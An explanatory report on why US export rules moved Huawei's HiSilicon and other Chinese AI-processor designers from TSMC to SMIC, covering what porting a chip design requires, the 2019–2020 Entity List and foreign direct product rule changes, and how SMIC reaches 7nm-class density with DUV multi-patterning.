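# How Chinese AI chip designers were forced from TSMC to SMIC

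## Why can a finished chip design not simply be moved to another foundry?

Most companies that sell advanced processors are fabless, meaning they design chips and pay another company, a foundry, to manufacture them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). From 2020 the United States used export rules to stop TSMC from making advanced chips for HiSilicon, the design arm of the Chinese company Huawei, and later for other Chinese designers of artificial intelligence (AI) processors. These designers turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese foundry, and had to redesign their chips for its factories. The expense and effort this took depend largely on how much of a chip design belongs to the designer and how much works only in one foundry's plant.

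Fabless companies exist because chip plants are so expensive. Timothy Prickett Morgan, a journalist who covers IBM's server business, put the price of a plant of reasonable capacity for 7nm chips at around $10 billion (*IBM Versus GlobalFoundries*, 2021). IBM once made its own server chips but could no longer fill its plants. According to IBM's complaint in *International Business Machines Corporation v. GlobalFoundries U.S. Inc* (2021), it handed two plants and about 16,000 patents and patent applications to the foundry GlobalFoundries in 2015, and also paid it $1.5 billion. A foundry spreads the cost of its plants over many customers' orders, which few designers could do alone.

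### What a name like "7nm" means

Foundries sell their manufacturing processes under names such as 7nm or 5nm. These names used to be measurements in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* explains that until the mid-1990s the number roughly matched both the length of the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current, and the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one metal wire to the next. After that, the names stopped matching these dimensions. Transistors of the 130nm generation had 70nm gates, while Intel's 22nm process of 2011 had 26nm gates and a wire half-pitch of 40nm.

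The number in a process name, such as 7nm, is now a label for a generation. A 7nm-class process has about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the density of TSMC's first 7nm process. Companies apply these labels differently. EE Journal's *No More Nanometers* treats Intel's "10nm" as roughly equivalent to the "7nm" of TSMC and Samsung.

Two spacings describe a process better than its name does. The contacted gate pitch is the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the smallest distance between neighbouring wires. Their product is a good estimate of the smallest area a transistor can take up. Engineers also draw everything else on a grid formed by these spacings, so a layout drawn for one pair does not fit another.

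eeNews Europe's *SMIC process is 7nm says Tech Insights* reports that TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found wider spacings for gates, metal wires and fins (the upright slivers of silicon that form the transistors) in SMIC's 7nm process than in N7+, a variant of TSMC's 7nm process. Even equal density would not make a design portable. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that a later SMIC process, N+3, matches the density of TSMC's N6 but is more complex and has worse efficiency and process control.

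### What moves with the designer

Designers of an AI processor first choose its architecture, including how many matrix-multiplication engines it will have and how wide they will be, how much memory will sit on the die (the single piece of silicon cut from a wafer), and how fast data must travel between the blocks. Almost all of this is independent of the factory, except for area. According to *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), architects give each block an area budget, and the area a block needs depends on the manufacturing process. The same blocks take more silicon on a less dense process. A lithography machine exposes a field of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, which limits the size of the die, so the designer of a very large chip may have to cut something out or spread the design over several dies.

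Engineers next write the behaviour of each block as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies which data move between which storage elements at every tick of the clock. The code does not specify transistors, so it carries over to a new foundry. Testing it can take up to 70% of the effort in a project, and most of that work carries over too, because engineers simulate the code and compare the results with the intended behaviour, which does not depend on who will make the chip.

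Software also carries over, because programmers write drivers and firmware for the architecture, often on emulators months before any chip exists. Tesla designs its own AI chips and relies on this, since it plans to have both TSMC and Samsung make its AI5 chip. Elon Musk, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*, said the two versions will differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", but the goal is for the software to work identically on both.

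The code may still need changes. A signal has to pass through the slowest chain of gates on the chip within one clock cycle, which lasts 0.2 nanoseconds at 5 GHz. If the new foundry's transistors are slower, the signal takes too long. Engineers can then either lower the clock speed or split the chain in two by adding storage elements. Splitting the chain changes the code, which then has to be tested again.

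### What the designer must do again

A chip design starts to depend on one foundry at synthesis, when software turns the code into a network of logic gates. The software picks the gates from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small circuits that the foundry or a specialist vendor has laid out and measured for one process. A library for a leading process holds tens of thousands of cells, since each gate comes in several strengths and with several threshold voltages (the voltage at which a transistor switches on). TSMC's modern processes have six or more threshold voltages, while the first version of Intel's 18A had four, and a design that balances speed against leakage across six has no exact counterpart on a process with four. Wong and colleagues call changing the library the first and most impactful step in porting a design, and the one that causes the most rework.

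Engineers can use a technique called equivalence checking to prove mathematically that the new network of gates does the same thing as the code. But they have to determine the chip's speed, power use and area again.

The memory on the die also has to be redone. AI processors keep a lot of static memory (SRAM) close to their arithmetic units, and designers generate those blocks with a memory compiler, a program made for one specific process. The new blocks have different dimensions and delays, so designers have to adjust the layout of the die around them.

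Licensed parts are harder to move because the designer does not control them. Only about 20 to 30% of the code in a modern chip is custom. Designers reuse the rest from earlier projects or license it from vendors as IP blocks, which are ready-made parts such as a processor core or a memory interface. A block delivered as code can be moved like any other code. But an interface to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI processor in the same package, also has an analogue portion that sends and receives the electrical signals. Vendors typically supply that portion as finished layout for one manufacturing process.

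Analogue circuit design is hard to automate. Cadence, one of the three main suppliers of chip-design software, sells tools just for moving analogue circuits between TSMC's own processes, such as from N12 to N6. Even within one foundry, the software has to re-tune the circuit and build a new layout from groups of devices in the old one, according to the company's account in I-Connect007's *Cadence Custom/Analog Design Migration Flow Accelerates Adoption of TSMC Advanced Process Technologies*. If the vendor of a circuit block does not offer it on the new foundry's process, the designer has to find a substitute or build one.

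Physical design then starts almost from nothing. Engineers place the cells, lay out the power grid, build the network that distributes the clock signal and route the wiring through as many as 19 layers of metal. All these choices depend on the sizes of the cells and the resistance of the wires. Before the design goes to the foundry, it must pass sign-off. Engineers check the layout against the foundry's geometric rules, which can fill a manual of more than 1,000 pages, and check that every signal arrives on time with fast and slow transistors, at high and low voltages and temperatures. A layout that passed these checks for TSMC won't necessarily pass them for another foundry.

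The designer sends the new layout to the foundry, a step called tape-out. The foundry uses it to make a set of masks, the plates that hold the pattern for each layer. The old masks can't be reused because they carry the old layout. A new set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars, and a foundry that needs several exposures to print one fine layer needs more masks. The first version of a chip rarely goes into production, and each correction can require more masks and add months.

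Packaging can change as well. In TSMC's CoWoS packaging, processor dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a shared silicon base. If the dies made at another foundry have different dimensions, the designer will need a new base for them and perhaps another company to assemble the package.

### The process design kit

Nearly everything on the list of work to redo goes back to one package of files, the process design kit (PDK). The foundry supplies it, and it contains all that design software needs to know about one process. Wong and colleagues list its main parts:

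- the outline of each standard cell and the position of its connections
- tables of how long each cell takes to switch and how much power it uses, with a separate file for each combination of manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature
- models of the electrical behaviour of single transistors
- adjustable transistor layouts for analogue work
- data for calculating the resistance and capacitance of every wire
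- the design rules, thousands of limits on widths, spacings and densities

*Understanding the PDK Generation Process* (Shaji, 2026) gives a shorter list that agrees with this one. The listed items are measurements of one factory's output. If engineers checked a design for SMIC against TSMC's tables, the software would calculate delays for transistors SMIC does not make and approve wires SMIC's machines may be unable to print.

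There is also a legal obstacle, because foundries release their kits only under non-disclosure agreements and decide who sees them and when. Large customers who help develop a process may get access more than three years before production, while ordinary customers wait for a later version. IP vendors also need the kit and several months of engineering before they can offer their blocks on the process. A designer who changes foundry therefore depends on the new foundry's relations with those vendors as well as its own. Designers learn from the kit how the transistors behave but not the recipe for making them, which protects the foundry.

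Kits also change as a process matures. The earliest versions are based only on simulation. Version 0.5 includes data from early test wafers, and serious design work usually starts with that version, on small test chips. Version 1.0 is for production. Early customers had version 0.3 of Intel's 18A kit in September 2022. Intel released version 1.0 in July 2024 and launched its own first processors on the process in January 2026. A designer who moves to a foundry with a new process has to work with rules that may change during the design.

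### How long a port takes

Reliable published estimates of how long it takes to move a design between two 7nm-class processes are hard to find, since companies have little reason to disclose them. Some dates are available for IBM's Power10 server processor. IBM was developing it for GlobalFoundries' 7nm process when the foundry announced on 16 August 2018 that it would stop work on that process. IBM took the chip to Samsung, which made it on what The Next Platform describes as Samsung's own 7nm process. In June 2021 Morgan expected the first machines to ship in the third quarter of that year, about three years after GlobalFoundries' announcement.

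Three years probably overstates the time a pure port would take, because Power10 also had a new internal design, much of which Morgan suspects IBM had meant for the following generation. IBM also had no finished chip to move, because the GlobalFoundries process never reached production. IBM alleged in a lawsuit that it had put at least $188 million into supporting that process. The companies later settled, according to heise online's *IBM and Globalfoundries reach agreement in billion-euro legal dispute*. The figure covers IBM's spending on the old process, so it is a poor guide to the cost of moving to the new one.

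The shorter estimate comes from adding up the steps. Wong and colleagues put the time from tape-out to first silicon at 8 to 12 weeks, though elsewhere they allow three to four months for fabrication. Most of the layout work comes before that, as do the several months vendors need if the licensed blocks do not yet exist on the new process. The minimum therefore looks like about half a year, if nothing goes wrong and the chip needs no second version. Neither end of the range, half a year to three years, is a measurement of a port. IBM was also free to choose any foundry that would take its order.

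### The two US rules that took away the choice

Chinese designers lost that freedom through two legal tools. One is the Entity List, which names organisations that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to its national security or foreign policy interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the list. Anyone sending a listed organisation the goods or technology specified in its entry needs a licence first.

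The Entity List alone would not have stopped a Taiwanese foundry from selling chips it made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) closes that gap by extending US export controls to certain goods made abroad. According to BIS, the Entity List version of the rule covers items that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that come from a plant built with it. BIS requires a licence for these items whenever an organisation with a particular footnote on the list is a party to the transaction.

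## How did HiSilicon lose access to TSMC in 2020?

The US government created the Entity List version of the FDPR in 2020 specifically for Huawei. By then HiSilicon depended on TSMC for its most advanced chips. HiSilicon was founded in 2004 and was a minor name in the chip business for most of its history. But by 2020 it had about 7,000 employees, and its Kirin phone processors were reputed to match those of Apple and Qualcomm, according to a Reuters article republished by TechCentral that May. In late 2018 Apple and Huawei were the only companies selling phones with 7nm processors, and TSMC made the processors for both, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

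TSMC also used 7nm-class processes to make HiSilicon's other large chips, the Kunpeng server processors and the Ascend 910. Huawei launched the Ascend 910, an AI processor made on N7+, in 2019. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer, after Apple, according to Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020).

### Why TSMC could still supply Huawei in 2019

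The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei on the Entity List on 16 May 2019, together with 68 affiliates outside the United States, including HiSilicon. The reasons given in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) concerned a federal indictment in New York rather than chips. The indictment charged Huawei with 13 counts, including supplying American financial services to Iran without a licence and conspiring to obstruct the Treasury office that runs the Iran sanctions. The licence requirement covered everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export control rules. BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it would normally refuse them.

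Most chips made in Taiwan were not subject to the EAR. A foreign-made product came under the EAR if it contained more than a certain share of controlled US content, or if the FDPR applied to it. The FDPR was narrow at the time because both the US technology and the foreign product had to be under national security controls, which cover relatively few goods, as the law firm alert *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions* explains.

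That left the content test, which had a 25% threshold. TSMC said at a technology symposium that licensed designs and materials counted towards the threshold but its chipmaking machines did not, so its chips for Huawei needed no licence. India TV's *TSMC to continue making semiconductors for Huawei* cites the Nikkei Asian Review for this. OCAC News reported that TSMC kept supplying HiSilicon even after the British chip designer Arm suspended its business with Huawei.

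The listing made TSMC more important to Huawei. Industry sources told CSIS that American chip companies were losing sales mainly because Huawei was replacing their chips with its own designs, which foreign foundries made. Huawei said that 8% of the 50,000 5G base stations it sold in 2019 contained no US technology and used HiSilicon chips instead.

### What made a wafer subject to US control in May 2020

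The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), effective 15 May 2020. Under the new text, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), the machines a foundry used could bring its chips under US export controls, which was not the case under TSMC's reading of Huawei's 2019 Entity List listing. The new rule applied to wafers of Ascend dies made at TSMC.

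The foundry first had to check whether its plant, or a "major component" of it, was the direct product of certain US technology or software. If so, the rule applied. A major component meant any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. Machines made outside the United States counted if their makers had built them with the listed technology, and one essential machine was enough. Some of the listed technologies were under much lighter controls than the old FDPR had required.

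The rule covered a wafer only if Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced the design, whether or not the design itself was subject to US control. The foundry also had to know that the chips were destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate. A wafer that met all these conditions needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.

Another part of the rule covered HiSilicon's designs if it had made them with listed US design software. HiSilicon could keep using software it already had.

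BIS let foundries finish work in progress. Wafers that had started production before 15 May could go to Huawei without a licence if they left before 14 September, a period roughly as long as fabrication can take. One commenter asked BIS to extend the period to six months to fit a more realistic production cycle. BIS refused, saying that it had worked out the length with many producers and that no other producer had asked for more time.

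### Why a Taiwanese foundry had to obey

The EAR apply to goods, wherever the seller is based. Global Trade Magazine reports that they generally forbid anyone in the world to supply Huawei's listed affiliates with covered items without a licence. Under the May rule, a foreign company that knowingly did so violated US regulations, according to *The Commerce Department Modifies “Direct Product Rule”*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

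A US rule had force in Taiwan largely because TSMC could not do without American suppliers. Nearly all chip factories buy from the same equipment makers, led by the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Tokyo Electron of Japan sells machines that compete with some of theirs, but engineers tune a production line as a whole and can't easily swap one machine for another. In TechCentral, Dan Hutcheson, head of the market research firm VLSI Research, compared such a swap to a heart transplant.

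A foundry that openly defied the rule would also have risked being added to the Entity List itself, and so losing the machines that all its other customers depended on. TSMC complied and gave up its second-largest customer.

As written, the rule also required SMIC to get a licence to make HiSilicon's chips. It applies to any plant outside the United States and to transfers within a single country, and SMIC buys from the same American equipment makers as TSMC. But TSMC had far more to lose from breaking the rule, since Apple and many other customers outside China relied on its chipmaking.

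### The August 2020 extension

The May rule left Huawei two ways around it. It covered only chips that Huawei or its affiliates had designed, so Huawei could still buy another company's chips, even chips made at the same foundry. Doug Fuller of the Chinese University of Hong Kong mentioned talk of Huawei using Samsung processors in its phones. TSMC could also send HiSilicon's chips to a manufacturer that assembled Huawei's devices and shipped them straight to Huawei's customers. US officials said they would watch for such shipments.

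The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed both routes on 17 August 2020. *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applied the licence requirement regardless of who had designed the chip. A chip made in a plant with the listed kind of equipment needed a licence if the seller knew it would go into, or help to make or develop, any part or device that Huawei produced, purchased or ordered. The same applied if Huawei took part in the transaction in any role, such as buyer, intermediary or end user. BIS also clarified that the rule covered both finished and unfinished wafers.

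Hunter and Wu (2020) wrote in *U.S. puts new curbs on access by China's Huawei to U.S. technology* that the change targeted commercially available chips. The law firm Orrick similarly wrote in *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020) that the change was reportedly meant to stop Huawei from buying foreign chips instead of making its own.

Industry complaints also played a part. Companies had told BIS that they could not trace who had designed what, because several firms often contribute to one chip. BIS solved this by dropping the rule's design criterion, which made the rule easier to follow and much broader.

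An industry association asked BIS to exempt older technology, such as analogue chips made on 28nm to 130nm processes. BIS refused. Its one concession was to consider licences case by case for chips that could support only telecommunications below 5G, such as 4G. This later shaped Huawei's phones. BIS also added 38 affiliates to the list, bringing the total to 152.

### The last orders and the stockpile

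TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and had no plan to ship wafers to it after 14 September, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020). Liu did not say whether TSMC would apply for a licence.

These dates limited what Huawei could gain from rush orders. A HiSilicon chip qualified for the grace period only if TSMC had started making it before the rule took effect. After that, Huawei could only collect wafers already in production, and could not use the four months to build up a larger stock of its own designs unless it had placed the orders in advance.

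Until 17 August, Huawei could still buy other companies' chips from factories abroad, which CSIS says allowed a "massive stockpiling effort". Industry sources had already told Reuters in May that Huawei had a stockpile. Under the August rule, chips already in production by 17 August could still ship until 14 September.

The size of the stockpile is uncertain. To make it last, Huawei sold most of its consumer phone business, which became a separate company called Honor, and its Intel-based server business, now called XFusion. This let Huawei save its chips for network equipment and premium phones.

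Taiwan News reports that TSMC says it has shipped nothing to Huawei since mid-September 2020. However, some TSMC-made dies later reached Huawei through a third party.

### What happened to Huawei's phones

Huawei's phone business suffered most because phones needed far more advanced chips than its other products. CSIS reports that Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019. Early in 2023, the company told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year, 88% fewer than in 2019. Huawei's total revenue fell by 28.5% between 2020 and 2021.

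The loss of TSMC does not explain all of this decline. The 2023 phone figure was a hope rather than a result, and Huawei had sold Honor by then, so the two phone figures do not cover the same business. The sale also distorts the revenue comparison. Huawei's sales abroad had already collapsed before May 2020 because it could no longer use key Google software on its phones. But Huawei sold Honor largely because it was short of chips, so part of the decline from that sale also traces back to the 2020 rules.

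Huawei kept some foreign suppliers. BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for them between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters analysis that CSIS cites, though actual deliveries may have been lower. CSIS says the controls had essentially cut Huawei off from 5G phones, and the licences did not change that. Huawei returned to the 5G phone market in August 2023 with the Mate60 Pro, which used a HiSilicon processor that SMIC made. It then raised its forecast for 2023 to about 40 million phones, still a sixth of the 2019 figure.

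### What the US government said it wanted

The official aims changed between 2019 and 2020. The first listing was a response to the Iran case, and CSIS says the national security concern at that stage was mainly Huawei's 5G network equipment. A year later the target was Huawei's chip supply. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* says the May rule was meant to restrict Huawei's ability to use US technology and software to design its semiconductors and have them made abroad. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, complained that Huawei was getting around the listing by developing its own chips, but said this effort was "still dependent on U.S. technologies", a dependence the rule was meant to exploit.

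In August, the United States aimed to restrict foreign-made chips for Huawei "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology*. BIS also gave a commercial reason, writing that sellers whose chips were already under US control were at a disadvantage while Huawei could buy similar chips elsewhere. On the day of the announcement, President Trump gave a different reason, telling Fox News that the United States did not want Huawei's equipment "because they spy on us" (O'Brien, 2020, *Trump administration imposes new Huawei restrictions*).

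CSIS describes a more ambitious goal of keeping Huawei and SMIC from designing and making chips more advanced than 10nm. That threshold comes from the terms on which BIS listed SMIC in December 2020. The Huawei rules of May and August have no such threshold, and BIS had considered and rejected a technology cut-off for them. Whether the rules succeeded therefore depends on the goal. If the aim was to stop foreign foundries from making Huawei's chips with US technology, TSMC's withdrawal in September 2020 largely achieved it, but a 7nm-class HiSilicon chip from SMIC counts as a failure against the 10nm goal.

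HiSilicon lost TSMC as the foundry for its Ascend 910 because the Commerce Department's rules applied to every chip HiSilicon designed. Neither of the department's two announcements mentions AI processors.

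## How does SMIC make 7nm-class chips without EUV lithography?

Chinese designers could turn to SMIC only because it had learned to make 7nm-class chips with older lithography machines. A lithography machine transfers a pattern to a wafer by shining light through a mask onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, called resist. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5nm. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and US pressure has kept them out of China (Jones, 2022, *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*). SMIC instead uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, with a wavelength of 193nm. To make finer lines than this light can print in one exposure, SMIC forms a single layer in several steps, a method called multi-patterning.

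### How fine a line 193nm light can print

The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest feature a lithography machine can print. ASML writes it as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, which for a pattern of equal lines and gaps is the half-pitch, the width of one line. The wavelength is λ, and NA is the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens collects. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, such as the resist and how the light falls on the mask. Its physical minimum is 0.25, and production gets harder to control as k1 approaches it.

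The best DUV machines fill the space between the lens and the wafer with water, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. With a k1 of 0.28, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40nm. The physical limit is about 36nm. ASML lists a resolution of 38nm for the TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi, a widely used machine of this type, which corresponds to a k1 of about 0.27.

A half-pitch of 40nm means a pitch of 80nm from one line to the next. That is too coarse for a 7nm-class process, in which the tightest wires have a pitch of about 40nm and the gates about 57nm. Standard EUV machines can easily print these dimensions, because with their numerical aperture of 0.33 the same k1 gives a half-pitch of about 11nm.

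### How to print finer lines than the light allows

The most direct form of multi-patterning repeats the lithography and etching steps. To make lines with a 40nm pitch, the factory prints every other line at an 80nm pitch and etches them into a hard protective layer. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the missing lines in the gaps, and etches again. Finally, it transfers both sets of lines together into the material below. Each additional round needs its own mask.

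This method depends on how accurately the machine places the second pattern over the first. Any misplacement is called overlay error. If the lines and gaps are each 20nm wide and the second pattern lands 3.5nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 16.5nm and 23.5nm. The narrow gaps raise the risk of a short circuit and change the electrical behaviour of the wires on either side.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this by using a thin film to set the spacing:

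1. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at a pitch of 80nm and trims them to a width of 20nm.
2. It deposits a 20nm film over the whole surface, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches straight down, which clears the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it standing on the mandrels' sides.
4. It removes the mandrels, so that two thin walls, called spacers, remain for each one.
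5. It uses the spacers as a stencil to etch the layer below.

This process produces lines with a 40nm pitch, or 20nm half-pitch, from a single exposure. Their spacing depends on the width of the mandrels and the thickness of the film, which factories can control more tightly than the placement of a second mask.

Self-aligned quadruple patterning goes through the cycle twice. The spacers from the first round serve as mandrels for the second, so each printed line produces four. This reduces an 80nm pitch to 20nm, or a half-pitch of 10nm. Jones says a 20nm pitch is small enough for anything a 3nm process needs.

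But spacers only produce long parallel lines, and they form closed loops around the ends of the mandrels. The factory has to use further exposures, with cut masks, to open the loops and break the lines into separate pieces. So a self-aligned layer may need one exposure to create its lines and several more to make them into a usable circuit.

### Why the DUV route was open

TSMC had already shown that a 7nm process could work without EUV. Its first 7nm process, N7, went into volume production in April 2018 and used only DUV light, according to AnandTech's *TSMC* (2018). *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) reports that TSMC used ASML's NXT:1980i machines to bring N7 above 100,000 wafers a month at very high yield, and that Intel used the same series for its comparable process. SMIC could also buy machines from that series.

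TSMC first used EUV in volume production for N7+, the N7 variant used to make HiSilicon's Ascend 910. Shilov (2019), in *TSMC*, reported that N7+ used EUV for up to four layers, and that TSMC claimed 15% to 20% higher transistor density and 10% lower power consumption than N7. AnandTech had described the EUV layers as non-critical and said TSMC used EUV on them mostly to speed up production and learn how to use the machines. TechPowerUp's *TSMC 7 nm Second-Generation EUV Chips Taped Out* (2018) reported that TSMC planned to use EUV for up to 14 layers in N5, its next major process.

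*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that Huawei was the only customer for TSMC's N7+ and among the first for N5. HiSilicon therefore had to move designs from processes that used EUV to one that did not. SMIC could follow TSMC's path to N7, but no commercial DUV-only process existed at 5nm.

### N+1 and the bitcoin-mining chip

SMIC has published little about its advanced processes, so most of what outsiders know comes from companies that buy finished products and cut the chips open. The first evidence of a SMIC 7nm process came in 2022 from the MinerVa, a bitcoin-mining chip described in TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*. The chips had been shipping since July 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*.

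Jones put the density of this process, N+1, at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, very similar to that of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7nm processes. SMIC reached this density with looser spacings, matching the gate pitch and second metal layer (M2) pitch of TSMC's older 10nm process and using an even larger fin pitch.

SMIC made up for this with more compact standard cells. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the number of M2 wires that fit across the cell. Cells on N+1 were 6 tracks high, compared with 8.25 on TSMC's 10nm process. SMIC also separated neighbouring cells with a single diffusion break, an insulating gap that takes up one gate position instead of two.

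TechInsights said its initial images suggested that SMIC's process was "a close copy" of TSMC's 7nm process. Jones accepted that SMIC may have borrowed parts of it, but noted that SMIC's spacings are looser and that some of its features are more advanced than those in TSMC's first version. Designers moving from TSMC to SMIC need a new layout either way.

Jones read the wide gate pitch as a sign that SMIC was still struggling. The pitch has to fit the gate, the contact beside it and an insulating spacer between them, so a factory that can't shrink these parts without losing performance needs a wider pitch.

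A mining chip was also an easy place to start because it is less sensitive to variation between transistors, according to TechInsights, cited by eeNews Europe. TechInsights initially thought the MinerVa might lead to a "true" 7nm process with small memory cells as well as small logic, both of which AI processors need. The chip showed that SMIC could print 7nm-class logic, but it was weak evidence that SMIC could make a large processor.

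### N+2 and the Kirin 9000S

Stronger evidence came in 2023 with the Kirin 9000S, the phone processor that brought Huawei back to the 5G market. TechInsights identified the process as SMIC's N+2 from its gate, fin and metal pitches. The features it measured were larger than those of the 5nm processes it had examined, although China's state-controlled Global Times called the process 5nm-class, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions*.

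The Kirin 9000S measured 107 square millimetres, only 2% more than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made on N5. But the newer chip had fewer AI cores, which Ahmad and Wagner think Huawei cut to save area, so the similar sizes do not show that SMIC's process was as dense as N5.

Ahmad and Wagner's measurements allow a better estimate. They put N+2's cell height at 252nm and imply a gate pitch of about 63nm and an M2 pitch of about 42nm. Six wires at that pitch add up to 252nm, matching the six-track cells that TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* describes.

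### N+3 and the Kirin 9030

SMIC's third process, N+3, was used to make the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin with a MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a later version of N7 with the same spacings. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre and N6 has 107.7 million, by a standard measure that averages the areas of two common types of cell.

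That measure can also be used to estimate the density of N+2. If the cells are otherwise alike, density is inversely proportional to gate pitch times cell height. For N+2 this gives 113.4 × (57 × 228) / (63 × 252), or about 93 million transistors per square millimetre. The same calculation for N6 gives the published figure of 107.7 million.

| Process | Chip examined | Gate pitch | Tightest metal pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
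|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+1 | MinerVa bitcoin miner | same as TSMC's 10nm | M2 same as TSMC's 10nm | 89 |
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000S, 9020 | about 63nm | about 40nm | about 93 (estimate) |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030 | 57nm | 32.5nm | 113 |
| TSMC N6 | MediaTek Helio G99 | 57nm | about 40nm | 108 |
| TSMC N5 | none | about 51nm | about 30nm | about 138 |

The N+1 figure comes from Jones and may not be strictly comparable with the others, which rest on Ahmad and Wagner's method.

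SMIC's N+3 process runs close to the limits of its machines. The lowest wiring layer, M0, has a pitch of 32.5nm, which is too fine for double patterning and consistent with quadruple patterning. The next two layers, at 38nm and 40nm, are at the limit of double patterning. Some higher layers have a pitch of 80 to 82nm, which a single exposure can just print. SMIC probably makes the fins by printing mandrels at a 128nm pitch, then quadrupling the lines to reach a 32nm pitch. Printing at 128nm is easy, so most of the difficulty is in the deposition and etching that follow.

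SMIC also placed the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor rather than off to the side, which reduces the height of each logic cell. TSMC's N6 does not do this. On-chip memory cells shrank by about 19% from N+2, but N+2's were unusually large, so SMIC was partly catching up.

### Does N+3 count as 5nm?

Before the Kirin 9030 was taken apart, observers guessed that SMIC had made it on a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) concluded that SMIC had used N+3, a scaled version of its 7nm-class technology that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

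N+3 is a 7nm-class process, slightly ahead of N6, with about 18% fewer transistors per square millimetre than N5. The best argument for calling it 5nm is its 32.5nm M0 pitch, which is close to the tightest pitch of a typical 5nm process and smaller than the 36nm in the first processors on Intel's much newer 18A. But M0 only connects transistors within a cell, and transistor density also depends on the gate pitch, the cell height and the layers above.

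Patel and colleagues predicted in 2023 that SMIC's N+3 would be a 5nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and that a true 5nm chip would follow in 2025 or 2026. N+3 arrived on time but fell well short of that density.

Analysts disagree about where the improvement over N+2 came from. Tom's Hardware interpreted a short public summary from TechInsights to mean that the fin pitch and gate pitch had hardly changed. Ahmad and Wagner later measured a gate pitch 9.5% smaller than N+2's, along with shorter cells and more closely spaced wires. Their figures deserve more weight because they come from cross-sections of the chip.

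Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible N+4 process with a cell height of 198nm and a gate pitch of 54nm, which would match the density of TSMC's N5 at 137.8 million transistors per square millimeter. SMIC would have to reduce the M2 pitch to about 35nm and therefore use quadruple patterning on that layer too. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the step from N+2 to N+3.

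### What multi-patterning imposes on a chip design

Multi-patterning restricts the shapes an engineer can draw. Spacers produce straight parallel lines on a fixed grid, so the wires in each of the densest layers run in only one direction. On N+3, the even-numbered layers run horizontally and the odd-numbered ones vertically. A signal that has to change direction must move to another layer through a vertical connection, which adds resistance. The fins also follow a grid, apparently the same 32nm one across the whole die, for both logic and memory.

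TSMC's processes have similar restrictions, but on different grids. SMIC's N+2 and N+3 fit three M1 wires into the space of two gates, while TSMC's N6 has one M1 wire per gate. HiSilicon had already used the three-to-two ratio on TSMC's N7+ and N5, though the spacing was different.

Ahmad and Wagner also found only one type of standard cell in the Kirin 9030's logic, with two fins for each transistor. N6 offers a second type with three fins, which takes more space but switches faster, so designers use it where a signal would otherwise arrive late. One chip isn't enough to tell whether SMIC offers other types, but if N+3 has no three-fin cell, its users have one less way to fix a slow path.

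Cutting the lines requires high accuracy. The M0 wires on N+3 are 21.5 to 24nm wide, which leaves gaps of roughly 10nm between them. To remove part of one wire without touching its neighbours, a cut must have its edges inside those gaps, so it can be off by only about 5nm in either direction. That allowance has to cover overlay error, errors in the cut's size and edge roughness.

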